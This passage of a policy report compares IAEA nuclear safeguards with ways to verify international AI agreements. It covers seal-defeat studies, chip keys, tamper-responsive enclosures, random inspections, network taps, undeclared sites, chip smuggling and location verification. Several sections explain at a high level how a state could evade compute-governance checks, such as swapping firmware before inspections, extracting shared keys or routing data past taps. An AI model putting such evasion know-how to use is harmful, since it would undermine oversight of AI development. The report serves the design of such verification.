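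The team kept enlarging its sample of seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79 designs, and *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, covered 94, including electronic ones. The team defeated every design in both studies. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) demonstrated 289 different attacks on 198 seals, with at least one on each.

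The total eventually reached 244 seals and 393 attacks. The seals ranged from simple mechanical devices to advanced electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More than half were in use for critical applications, and about 19%, or some 46 designs, played a role in nuclear safeguards. In each timed test, one person who had practised the attack worked alone with low-tech methods. Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gives the overall results:

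| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking one more seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of attacks took much longer or needed more expensive tools. Repeating an attack cost very little, as it would with a reusable flaw in an AI chip.

More expensive seals took little longer to defeat. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports a correlation of 0.10 between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation. Each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds on average. More advanced technology helped only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.19.

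These results suggest that a better device alone would not solve the problem, but they do not show how often a state could fool the IAEA. They are averages over many kinds of seal, most of which had no role in nuclear safeguards. Even the 19% may include seals that protect a country's own material from thieves, because Americans also call that protection "safeguards". Johnston, Warner and colleagues themselves urge people in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* to appreciate how different domestic and international safeguards are. The tests also predate the IAEA's new passive seal by more than a decade.

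In one respect, though, the tests were easier on the seals than a government would be, because the attackers used simple tools and a state could use a well-equipped laboratory. Defeat times also matter less when the attacker is a state. A thief in a cargo yard may have only a minute alone with a container, but a government controls the building between inspections. If inspectors come once a month and there is no camera, a seal that takes a week to defeat is not much safer than one that takes 43 seconds. Inspectors mainly need to know how likely they are to notice the tampering afterwards, which defeat times do not measure.

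### Procedures, training and measuring again

Johnston believes that every seal can be defeated and that this will always be true, but that seals can still detect tampering effectively if people use them intelligently. Nobody expects a lock or a safe to be perfect either. How well a seal works depends heavily on what Johnston calls its use protocol, which covers how people buy, ship, store, install, inspect and dispose of the seal, keep records, and respond to signs of tampering. Johnston sees defeating a seal as mainly a matter of fooling people, even if the seal is electronic and a machine reads it.

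The team's own results support this. Argonne National Laboratory reports that 60% of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures. These more often involved changing how people install and inspect the seal than changing the seal itself. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but not particularly simple or cheap. Inspectors need training to use the countermeasures, because they have to know a seal's weaknesses, look for the likely attacks and have seen examples. Johnston and colleagues complained in 2002 that users almost never made such changes.

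IAEA inspectors already record each seal's identity and compare it with a reference, on site or at headquarters. The agency has been much slower to follow another accepted practice, replacing a seal design before attackers have had too long to study it. The metal seal had been in use for more than 50 years when its successor was ready.

The agency's requirement for a positive vulnerability assessment also fits poorly with Johnston's advice. Johnston argues that a seal cannot "pass" such an assessment, because the purpose is to find weaknesses and reduce them. Assessors who find none have, in Johnston's view, done the work badly and should start again. The IAEA does have to decide whether to use a seal, but approval should mean that inspectors know the remaining weaknesses and how to look for them. Johnston adds that sponsors rarely pay for the last steps of an assessment, in which the team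 perfects its attacks and rigorously tests both the attacks and the countermeasures.

Johnston's team also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to destroy that evidence. An anti-evidence seal starts with secret information showing that nobody has opened the container, and erases it as soon as somebody does. One prototype sits inside the container and generates a changing code that outsiders cannot predict. When someone opens the container, the device displays the code for that moment and erases all future ones. The inspector later checks whether the code matches the time of the official opening. The parts cost less than $8, and an inspector who had not checked the seal could not supply the right code. But the proposal comes from the same people who criticised the existing seals,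 and Johnston himself says any seal can be defeated.

Inspectors can protect themselves against a seal they wrongly trust by remeasuring some of the material. Suppose the state opens one of the 25 cabinets, empties four cans and restores the seal so well that inspectors who check every seal have only a 50% chance of noticing. If they also measure 80 cans chosen at random from the whole store, which on its own has a 50% chance of including an empty one, their combined chance of detecting the diversion rises to 75%. With 219 cans, it rises to 95%.

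Measuring 80 cans picked at random would require inspectors to open and reseal almost every cabinet, because the cans would come from nearly all of them. If inspectors instead emptied four randomly chosen cabinets and measured all 80 cans inside, they would have only a 16% chance of choosing the right cabinet, and the combined chance of detection would be 58%. Opening some of the seals makes inspectors surer of the material, but it reduces the work that the seals save.

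### When a seal is broken

Seals also break for innocent reasons. Someone may damage one by accident or have to open a container in an emergency, and the IAEA may have agreed in advance that the operator can remove certain seals after giving notice. Unless the state and the IAEA agree otherwise, the state must tell the IAEA by the fastest means available if a seal has been compromised or may have to be. If one seal in a thousand broke accidentally each year, the IAEA would have to explain about 24 broken seals among the 24,000 it verifies.

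The IAEA treats a broken seal as an anomaly, which does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. But inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge, so they can no longer rely on their earlier measurement. The same applies if they cannot reach the seals for a long time. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge over the declared material at Iran's bombed nuclear sites. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that inspectors who return there would first check whether the seals are intact and whether any material is missing.

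If inspectors find a broken seal on one of the 25 cabinets, they resolve the anomaly by measuring the plutonium in the 20 cans inside. If all 40 kg is there, the state has not diverted it, and the inspectors can put on a new seal. If four of the cans are empty, 8 kg is missing, and the case against the state no longer depends on how the seal was broken. This method works better for plutonium than it would for AI chips, because a state could use the chips and put them back before anyone counted them.

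## Tamper evidence on AI chips and servers

A seal on a can of plutonium only needs to record whether the can has been opened, because a state cannot take the metal without opening it. Opening the can leaves a cut wire or a log entry. A state that holds governed AI chips, however, can break the rules in at least four ways, some of which don't involve opening anything.

A state can remove a chip or replace it with another. It can alter the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip and would enforce many of the rules. It can copy the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. It can also disable a limit on use, such as an operation counter, and leave everything else working.

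Removing a chip is most like diverting nuclear material, and an ordinary seal on the server's case would reveal it. Firmware changes are harder to detect, because an operator can often make them over a cable and restore the approved version before inspectors arrive. Shavit warns that an owner could similarly install the monitoring firmware only shortly before an inspection, and suggests requiring chips to report the installation earlier. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. A disabled limit may show only in how the chip behaves once it reaches the limit, which inspectors might never see.

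A seal on the case therefore has to be combined with a record of activity kept by the chip itself. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current commercial GPUs, the processors that run most AI, have no trustworthy record of this kind, and even the H100 lacks sealed logging. Inspectors who find an intact seal on a server of H100s learn that nobody opened the case, but very little about what the chips have been doing.

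### Keys that identify a chip

Anyone can copy a printed serial number. A chip can identify itself more reliably with a private key, which it uses to sign a random number that the verifier has just chosen. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that H100s already contain a private key, but says that the most capable states could probably obtain it.

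The simplest design stores the key permanently on the chip, where a well-equipped laboratory might read it. The alternative is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that regenerates the key from tiny manufacturing differences each time the chip starts, so the chip holds no key while it is off. For example, the circuit can use the pattern of ones and zeros that memory cells take when the power comes on. But Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that the key still travels through the chip's wiring when it is used, and an attacker may be able to read it there.

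Even if nobody can copy a chip's key, a valid signature proves only that the right chip responded. The chip could still sign correctly with its operation counter disabled. For the signature to also be evidence that nobody has tampered with the chip, the verifier has to make sure that tampering makes the chip lose its key.

### Packaging, enclosures and racks

Tamper-evident packaging is the least ambitious option. Manufacturers could mount components so that removing and refitting them leaves visible damage. They could also pair components electronically, so that a processor does not work with an unpaired memory module.

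Petrie and Aarne think the seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections would be fairly simple to adapt to data centres. They accept that attackers can defeat some older seals, but doubt that anyone could do so on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without being noticed. The seal tests described earlier suggest that whether anyone would notice depends mostly on the cameras. The 32,150 H100s in the worked example would fill about 4,020 eight-chip servers. At the median time of 43 seconds a seal, one practised person could defeat a seal on each server in 48 hours of work.

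Data centres usually have cameras already, but inspectors would probably want to install their own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends pointing them at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies hardware or changes the cabling between servers. Cameras cannot detect firmware changes made over the network, but they can make physical attacks harder to hide. The same report suggests using them to back up firmware-enforced licences, which it considers very unlikely to withstand a state on their own.

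A more sophisticated enclosure reacts when somebody breaks into it. A fine mesh of conductors runs through its walls, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance. A drill or blade that cuts the mesh changes the reading. Other sensors can detect laser light, radiation or abrupt temperature changes, and a battery keeps them running when the main power is off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that responds to an intrusion by erasing the chip's private key, so the chip can no longer sign reports.

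Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip frequently send a signal that all is well, and that inspectors investigate any chip that misses one. This works like Johnston's anti-evidence seal, which erases a secret when somebody opens the container. Inspectors don't have to find a scratch, because a chip that has been tampered with stops sending the signal. With a daily signal, the verifier would know of a break-in within about a day, wherever the inspectors were. The verifier would also have to investigate every chip that had failed without being tampered with.

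The enclosure can serve as the PUF. Its circuits derive the key from the electrical properties of the mesh, so breaking the mesh makes the key impossible to regenerate, even if the enclosure has no battery. But measuring the mesh can take seconds, which is too slow to stop a fast attack, so designers would still want active sensors that react within milliseconds.

Some designs go further and destroy the chip, for example with a surge of high voltage. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary only if the hardware has to prevent future misuse, since evidence of tampering is enough for verification. A government might worry that a rival could trigger the mechanism and wreck its data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the detection and response circuits separate from everything else so that nobody can set them off remotely.

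Enclosures like these have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still judge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and find it hard to say what each additional device would cost the attacker. That cost matters because a state needs thousands of chips.

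AI chips are also much harder to enclose, because one chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A barrier around both has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam with no straight path to the inside, and using radio waves to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape.

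The size of the enclosure involves another compromise. A box around a whole server or rack is quicker to design than one fitted to a particular chip, but technicians have to open it more often. Suppose each chip has a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year:

| Enclosure | Chips inside | Chance that it needs opening within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single chip | 1 | 5% |
| Server | 8 | 34% |
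| Rack | 72 | 98% |

A fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 5,000 repairs a year, whether the chips are sealed in single-chip boxes or in racks of 72. Each repair exposes one chip to the technician with single-chip boxes, but 72 with sealed racks. Operators could open racks less often by putting spare chips in each one and leaving failed chips in place until several have accumulated.

False alarms that erased keys or destroyed hardware would be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, a 90-day training run on 32,150 individually enclosed chips would lose about eight. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even a small rate of false alerts could disrupt large clusters.

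### How far along the options are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how long each measure would take to design and put in place, starting from November 2024:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking their identifiers | High | Less than 1 year |
| Monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data centre | High | Less than 2 years |
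| Chip identities based on a protected key or a PUF | High | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Chips that stop working if somebody tampers with them | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor and enclosure that can enforce many kinds of rule | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means the estimators knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The estimators assumed political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

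The rating for tamper-evident chips is too favorable because the category includes video surveillance and seals. Cameras could be in place long before anyone knows how to make a chip that shows it has been altered. Measures that require new AI chips tend to take longer, because those chips need time to become a significant share of all computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, for security features built into new accelerators, reaching that share would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work.

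Measured probabilities of identification and false alarm would be more useful than estimates, but few measurements of any kind exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reported in 2025 that existing protections had not been tested extensively on high-performance AI chips, since most research concerned smart cards and other low-power devices. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype that detects intrusions from changes in radio waves inside the enclosure, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes.

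By May 2026, researchers were working on tamper-detection methods designed for AI hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a talk by Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute on detecting tampering from the hardware's own physical properties, but gives no detection rates. It says that confidential computing, the features newer chips use to prove which software they are running, typically offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The summary therefore calls for enclosures that prevent such attacks, or at least detect and record them.

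### Baker's tampering inspections

Baker sketched random inspections of chips in data centres, in storage and soon after manufacture. Inspectors would select chips by serial number or another unique identifier, so that the operator could not offer only chips it had not tampered with, and would examine each one for tampering. Visits should often come at random times and at short notice. To stop an operator from claiming that it has just shipped the selected chips elsewhere, Baker suggests a minimum time that each site must hold a chip.

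Shavit divides the examination into three steps. Inspectors confirm the serial number, which is often readable both on the chip and electronically. They collect the chip's logs. Then they check that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanism or with the circuit that accepts only approved firmware. They can do this in the data centre or at a neutral site, since servers are easy to remove and the operator can take out the storage drives first. A neutral site would suit an owner who does not want foreign inspectors in the building, and it could hold laboratory equipment too bulky to carry.

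The inspections would take up very little computing time. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. A 90% chance of catching the diversion of 32,150 H100s from a register of 10 million requires 717 checks. These would take up 71,700 chip-days, or about 0.002% of the 10 million chips' annual capacity.

Baker also worked out a much larger case, in which the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. Baker estimates that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year, so chip inspectors would check from about a third as many items as the IAEA to about three and a half times as many.

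Baker does not describe how an inspector would examine a chip for tampering, but lists secure and affordable methods of verifying hardware among the things that still need to be developed.

### What takes the place of measuring again

When a seal on a plutonium store breaks, inspectors can measure the metal again. For a chip, they have several partial substitutes.

Inspectors can have a chip sign a fresh challenge, which shows that something holding the chip's key is present. They can read out the firmware and compare it with the approved version. They can also run a standard calculation and compare the chip's speed, results and power use with those of a trusted chip. A state could design its alteration to stay inactive during these tests, which inspectors would probably have to make fairly predictable so that unaltered chips could pass.

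Inspectors can restore a chip to a known condition without finding out what happened to it, which they cannot do with plutonium. They erase the firmware, install a clean copy and issue a new key. This works if nobody has altered the circuits.

Checking a chip's circuits requires images of them. X-rays can show that somebody has opened and reassembled a package, generally without harming the chip, but they don't easily show the smallest features of a modern processor. A laboratory can see those features by stripping away the chip's layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. This process, called delayering, destroys the chip.

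Delayering destroys the chips, but inspectors need few of them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, delayering all 717 in the sample would destroy $21.5 million of hardware out of a stock worth $300 billion. The sample would grow as algorithms improved, reaching 6,445 chips worth $193 million after two years in the earlier example. Laboratory time is probably a tighter limit than the loss of hardware, since an H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

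Inspectors also need something to compare the pictures with. A second chip from the same production run would expose an alteration that the owner made later, but not one built into the whole run at the factory. To find a factory alteration, they would need the manufacturer's design, which is closely guarded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned layout with the design files as an open research problem. Even a perfect match might not rule out tampering, because researchers have shown that someone at the factory can sabotage a circuit by changing the impurities in the silicon, without adding or moving any wires. Such a change is extremely difficult to see even with an electron microscope.

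The largest difference from plutonium is that forbidden use leaves a chip intact, so inspectors cannot recover its history by examining it. Once they lose continuity of knowledge over a chip that keeps no reliable log, they can establish only what it will do from then on.

A verifier could treat a gap in monitoring as lost material. Suppose a seal on a rack of 72 chips breaks and nobody can say what the rack did for the previous 30 days. The verifier would count all 2,160 chip-days as possibly spent on a forbidden run. The run in the worked example needs about 2.9 million chip-days, equivalent to more than 1,300 such incidents. A verifier could therefore tolerate occasional broken seals, provided it kept a running total and the state could not cause them at will. For smaller runs, or for using a model that already exists, even one unexplained rack-month might be too much.

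### One stolen key and one shared flaw

If every chip has its own key, extracting one key lets a state imitate one chip. The state could use the real chip elsewhere and leave a small computer in the data centre to answer challenges in its place. That is about as serious as counterfeiting the seal on a single can. To hide 32,150 chips this way, the state would have to extract a key from each one. If each extraction took a laboratory team one day, ten teams would need almost nine years.

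The comparison with seals fails if one secret covers many chips. A state that stole just one key, either one shared by a whole product line or the one the manufacturer uses to certify new chips, could forge as many identities as it liked. Sampling would be almost useless for detecting the theft. If the state had opened only one chip out of 10 million, inspectors who checked 717 would have a 0.007% chance of picking it.

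Inspectors could still catch the state if it moved the real chips away, because the operator would have to produce the ones they selected. But if the state left the chips in their racks and used forged identities to send false reports, inspectors would find every chip present and untouched.

Manufacturers can avoid using the same keys across chips, but it is harder to avoid sharing other things, such as firmware. Petrie and Aarne discuss a scheme in which a chip that detects tampering loses the ability to decrypt its own firmware. A sophisticated attacker would need to obtain a usable copy of that firmware only once to revive all its disabled chips, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

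A design flaw can likewise affect every chip in a product line. The IAEA's experience with seals is of limited help here, because seals are cheap and the agency can replace a weak design without touching the plutonium. Replacing 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, by contrast, would cost $3 billion. A firmware update can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the permanent circuits remains for as long as the chip is in use. As explained earlier, a flaw that allows tampering without a trace limits the chance of detection, however many chips inspectors examine.

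*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests two ways to limit the damage from security flaws. Manufacturers could correct the flaws of each generation of accelerators in the next. Accelerators have a useful life of perhaps three years, so attackers would then have to start again with each generation. Manufacturers could also vary the security-critical parts of their designs, so that one flaw exposes only a fraction of all chips.

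Protecting against a state would take many different designs. If the 10 million chips were divided equally among four designs, a flaw in one would still expose 2.5 million, nearly 80 times the 32,150 that the state in the example needs. Keeping the exposed number below 32,150 would take more than 300 designs. But a state can use only the chips it holds, so an agreement could require each country's stock to include a mix of designs.

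### Monitoring from outside the chips

Inspectors would not need to trust the chips if they could watch everything that goes in and out of them. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner has declared. The taps could be added to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

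A more detailed design, still a working draft, is meant to make this acceptable to two rival states. It assumes that neither will ever fully trust a complex chip the other could have influenced. Specialists in nuclear disarmament have tried for about three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

The system would work roughly as follows:

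1. Passive splitters divert some of the light from the optical fibres that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Each tap turns the data into short fingerprints, from which nobody can reconstruct the content.
2. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. The owner keeps the original data or the means to reproduce it.
3. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The owner has to load the matching data into a closed auditing room inside its own data centre.
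4. Computers in the room confirm that the data fits the fingerprints, repeat some of the calculations, and check whether the work was allowed. They release only a brief result.

Each government supplies its own computers for the checks, and the results have to agree. The owner also sees a copy of everything that leaves the room, so the verifier's equipment can't leak trade secrets unnoticed. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as splitters and one-way links. These are cheap enough to remove at random and take apart in a laboratory, which solves much of the re-measurement problem that makes AI chips difficult to check.

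Sampling also makes audits of recorded work efficient. If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen pieces of work and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the recorded work broke the rules, regardless of how many chips produced it.

The draft aims to keep the added equipment below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, that means less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. These are targets, because nobody has built the complete system. Owners would also need extra storage and face constraints on how they run their models. Repeating a calculation exactly is hard on AI chips, since adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The owner would therefore have to record details such as how many requests the chips processed together.

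Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a model. A group of a few hundred chips can answer users' questions while exchanging little with the outside except text. If an H100 generates 500 word fragments a second, as assumed earlier, it produces only about 2 kilobytes of text a second. During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and an H100's fastest links to its neighbours can carry 900 gigabytes a second. Inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the entire training cluster or build taps that could sample these faster links.

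A cheating owner might also try to get data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power cables. Filters and jamming could reduce this, but engineers would have to test them in working data centres. Memory could also be hidden inside the boundary. One possible test is to fill all the memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it back. This would stop work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the servers contain storage drives. Some mismatches would come from faults, so the two governments would need to agree on how to tell a broken device from an attempt to cheat.

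The system would still depend on tamper evidence, because an owner who could reroute a fibre could bypass the tap. Inspectors would need seals, cameras and perhaps guards on the taps, the cables and the auditing room. But they would have fewer and simpler objects to protect, and a flaw in one manufacturer's AI chips would no longer disable every check at once. Baker and colleagues, who also consider power meters and other external sensors, expect that states could get around both built-in and external methods until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems.

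## Undeclared nuclear material and untracked chips

Seals, network taps and random samples protect only the chips that inspectors know about, usually from a list that the state supplies. This declaration is correct if everything on the list is present and as described, and complete if the state has left nothing off. Inspectors can have a 90% chance of detecting that a state has taken 32,150 H100s, one significant quantity (SQ) in the worked example, from a registered stock of 10 million. The same inspection has no chance of finding those chips if the state never registered them.

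A government that intends to cheat will choose the route with the lower risk of detection. If that risk is 90% with declared chips and 10% with hidden ones, it will use hidden chips. Inspectors would be no more likely to catch it if they raised the detection rate for declared chips to 99%.

### Iraq's secret enrichment plants

The IAEA learned that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in secret since the early 1980s, separately from the reactor fuel that inspectors counted twice a year. Its main method used calutrons, machines that bend a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field so that the lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and later published much of the technology, which most experts came to regard as obsolete.

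Iraqi scientists developed their calutrons at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited. The inspectors went only to the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and they had no routine right to enter the others. Iraq built its first full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a twin at Ash Sharqat. Calutrons use a lot of electricity, which might have revealed the plant at Tarmiya, but the builders buried the cables from a substation several kilometres away and put up no security fence.

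After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave IAEA inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than ordinary safeguards allow. That June they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to its enrichment programme in July. The programme had made only a small amount of low-enriched uranium, but several thousand people had worked on it for years without the IAEA noticing. The agency's counts of Iraq's declared fuel had been accurate throughout.

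### Looking for what a state leaves out

The IAEA already had some legal power to search for undeclared sites. INFCIRC/153 provides for special inspections when routine ones do not yield enough information, but the agency had never used them for this purpose. In 1992 its Board confirmed that it could. The Board also asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, states did not have to report a plant until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so a state could lawfully have an almost finished plant that inspectors had never heard of.

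The IAEA started Programme 93+2 in 1993 and hoped to complete it in two years. The programme divided further reforms into those that existing agreements permitted and those that needed new legal authority. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA Board approved in 1997. About 140 states now have such a protocol in force.

A state with an Additional Protocol has to report not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its fuel-cycle research even where no nuclear material is involved, and every building on a nuclear site. It also reports exports of specialised equipment and confirms imports on request, so the agency can compare what one country sold with what another received. Inspectors can ask to visit these places, normally at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site for another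 inspection. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the calutron buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about them, and inspectors already at the site could have asked to see inside the same day. Tarmiya would have been easier to hide, because it was not part of a declared site and inspectors would have needed a reason to go there.

Environmental sampling can supply a reason. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories pick out single particles of uranium and measure their isotopes. A grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram, but laboratories can still tell from it how far the uranium was enriched. The dust spreads through a plant and is very hard to clean away, so a sample taken years later can still contradict a state's account.

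Acquisition path analysis helps the agency decide where to look. It studies the routes a state could take to one SQ, and the state's inspection plan is also based on it. For each step that could happen at a hidden plant, analysts consider what the state would need and what traces it would leave. A calutron plant, for example, needs big magnets, vacuum pumps and a large power supply, some of which might show up in trade records or satellite images. The method only covers routes that analysts think of, and in the 1980s few of them would have listed calutrons.

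### A conclusion without a percentage

If a state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude in its annual findings only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state has both, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material did, provided it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. The agency calls this the broader conclusion. In recent years it has drawn this conclusion for a little over 70 states, roughly half of those with a protocol, and it is still evaluating the other half.

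The IAEA attaches no probability to the broader conclusion, and it is hard to see how it could. The sampling formula starts from the number of items in a store, but nobody has a list of secret plants to sample from. To estimate the chance that a state with a clean record is hiding a plant, the agency would need to know how likely the state was to build one and how likely inspectors were to notice it. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the state had built a plant. Finding nothing would lower that to about 1% if inspectors had an 80% chance of noticing a plant, but only to about 4% if they had a 20% chance.

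Nobody can measure either input, because the known cases are few and exclude every state that successfully hid its plants. Publishing the first input would also mean publicly judging each government's honesty, which the IAEA's member states would be unlikely to accept. A verifier of AI chips would face the same difficulty, and a treaty that promised "90% detection" without specifying what would be detected would mislead people.

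### How many chips have gone missing

A large stock of untracked chips already exists. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into the country in 2024 and 2025. If each were as fast as an H100, they would amount to 14 SQs and could in principle complete the run of 10^26 operations in under a week. If they averaged half an H100's speed, they would still amount to seven SQs.

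That figure comes from a statistical model, not a count of chips. Tavenner was interviewing Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips* with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers have to guess how much remains hidden. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is hidden, the total is ten times the known amount.

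Single deals can be large. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Those chips amount to a quarter of an SQ. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. None of these sources requires access to a data centre, and IAEA analysts use similar material.

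These chips are untracked rather than undeclared, because no agreement obliges China to report its accelerators. The owners are hiding them from American officials, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are. If China joined an agreement, it could declare the chips or leave some off its list. Other governments would struggle to prove an omission, because the seller's records end with the last distributor that admitted to having the chips. The 450,000 chips presumably belong to many owners, so nobody could run them as one cluster tomorrow, but a government that wanted to could gather a fourteenth of them, or about 32,000.

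### Timing a chip's reply

In the CSET study, Feldgoise and colleagues assessed five ways to locate a chip: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and one form of geolocation, which times a chip's replies to trusted servers, met all four requirements. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method did.

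The delay before a chip's signed reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of up to 100 km. If a server in Singapore gets its reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km, or within 300 km if the owner might have a radio link, which is faster than fibre. From Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, even a radio reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip look farther away by holding back the reply, but can't make it look closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore considers delays harder to fake than GPS positions, though much less precise.

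Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles (32 km) at best for the accuracy of location verification, equivalent to a timing error of about 0.3 milliseconds. That is more than enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. An export official only needs to know that a chip is not in China, but an inspector verifying an agreement *with* China would need to know whether the chip was in a declared hall and what it was doing there.

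The delay also doesn't identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion.

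A valid reply shows only where the key is, so a chip in China could appear to be in Singapore if its owner had extracted the key. Extraction would be difficult for smugglers but not for a state. CSET's cost comparison is about enforcing export controls, and its result might differ for a government with a good laboratory, because an inspector can ask to see the chip itself.

Regular timing checks have a considerable advantage against ordinary smuggling because diverting a registered chip that must respond every day creates a gap in a list, which inspectors know how to look for. Chips also stop responding because they are broken, in storage or disconnected. If 0.1% of 10 million chips were offline for these reasons on a given day, the verifier would see 10,000 gaps. Smuggling at the estimated rate for 2024 and 2025 would add about 620 a day, which nobody would notice at first. But after a month,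 about 18,500 chips would have stopped responding and never resumed.

### NVIDIA's requirement and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines data from the servers with communication delays. NVIDIA also visits customers' sites after delivery to check that products are still there.

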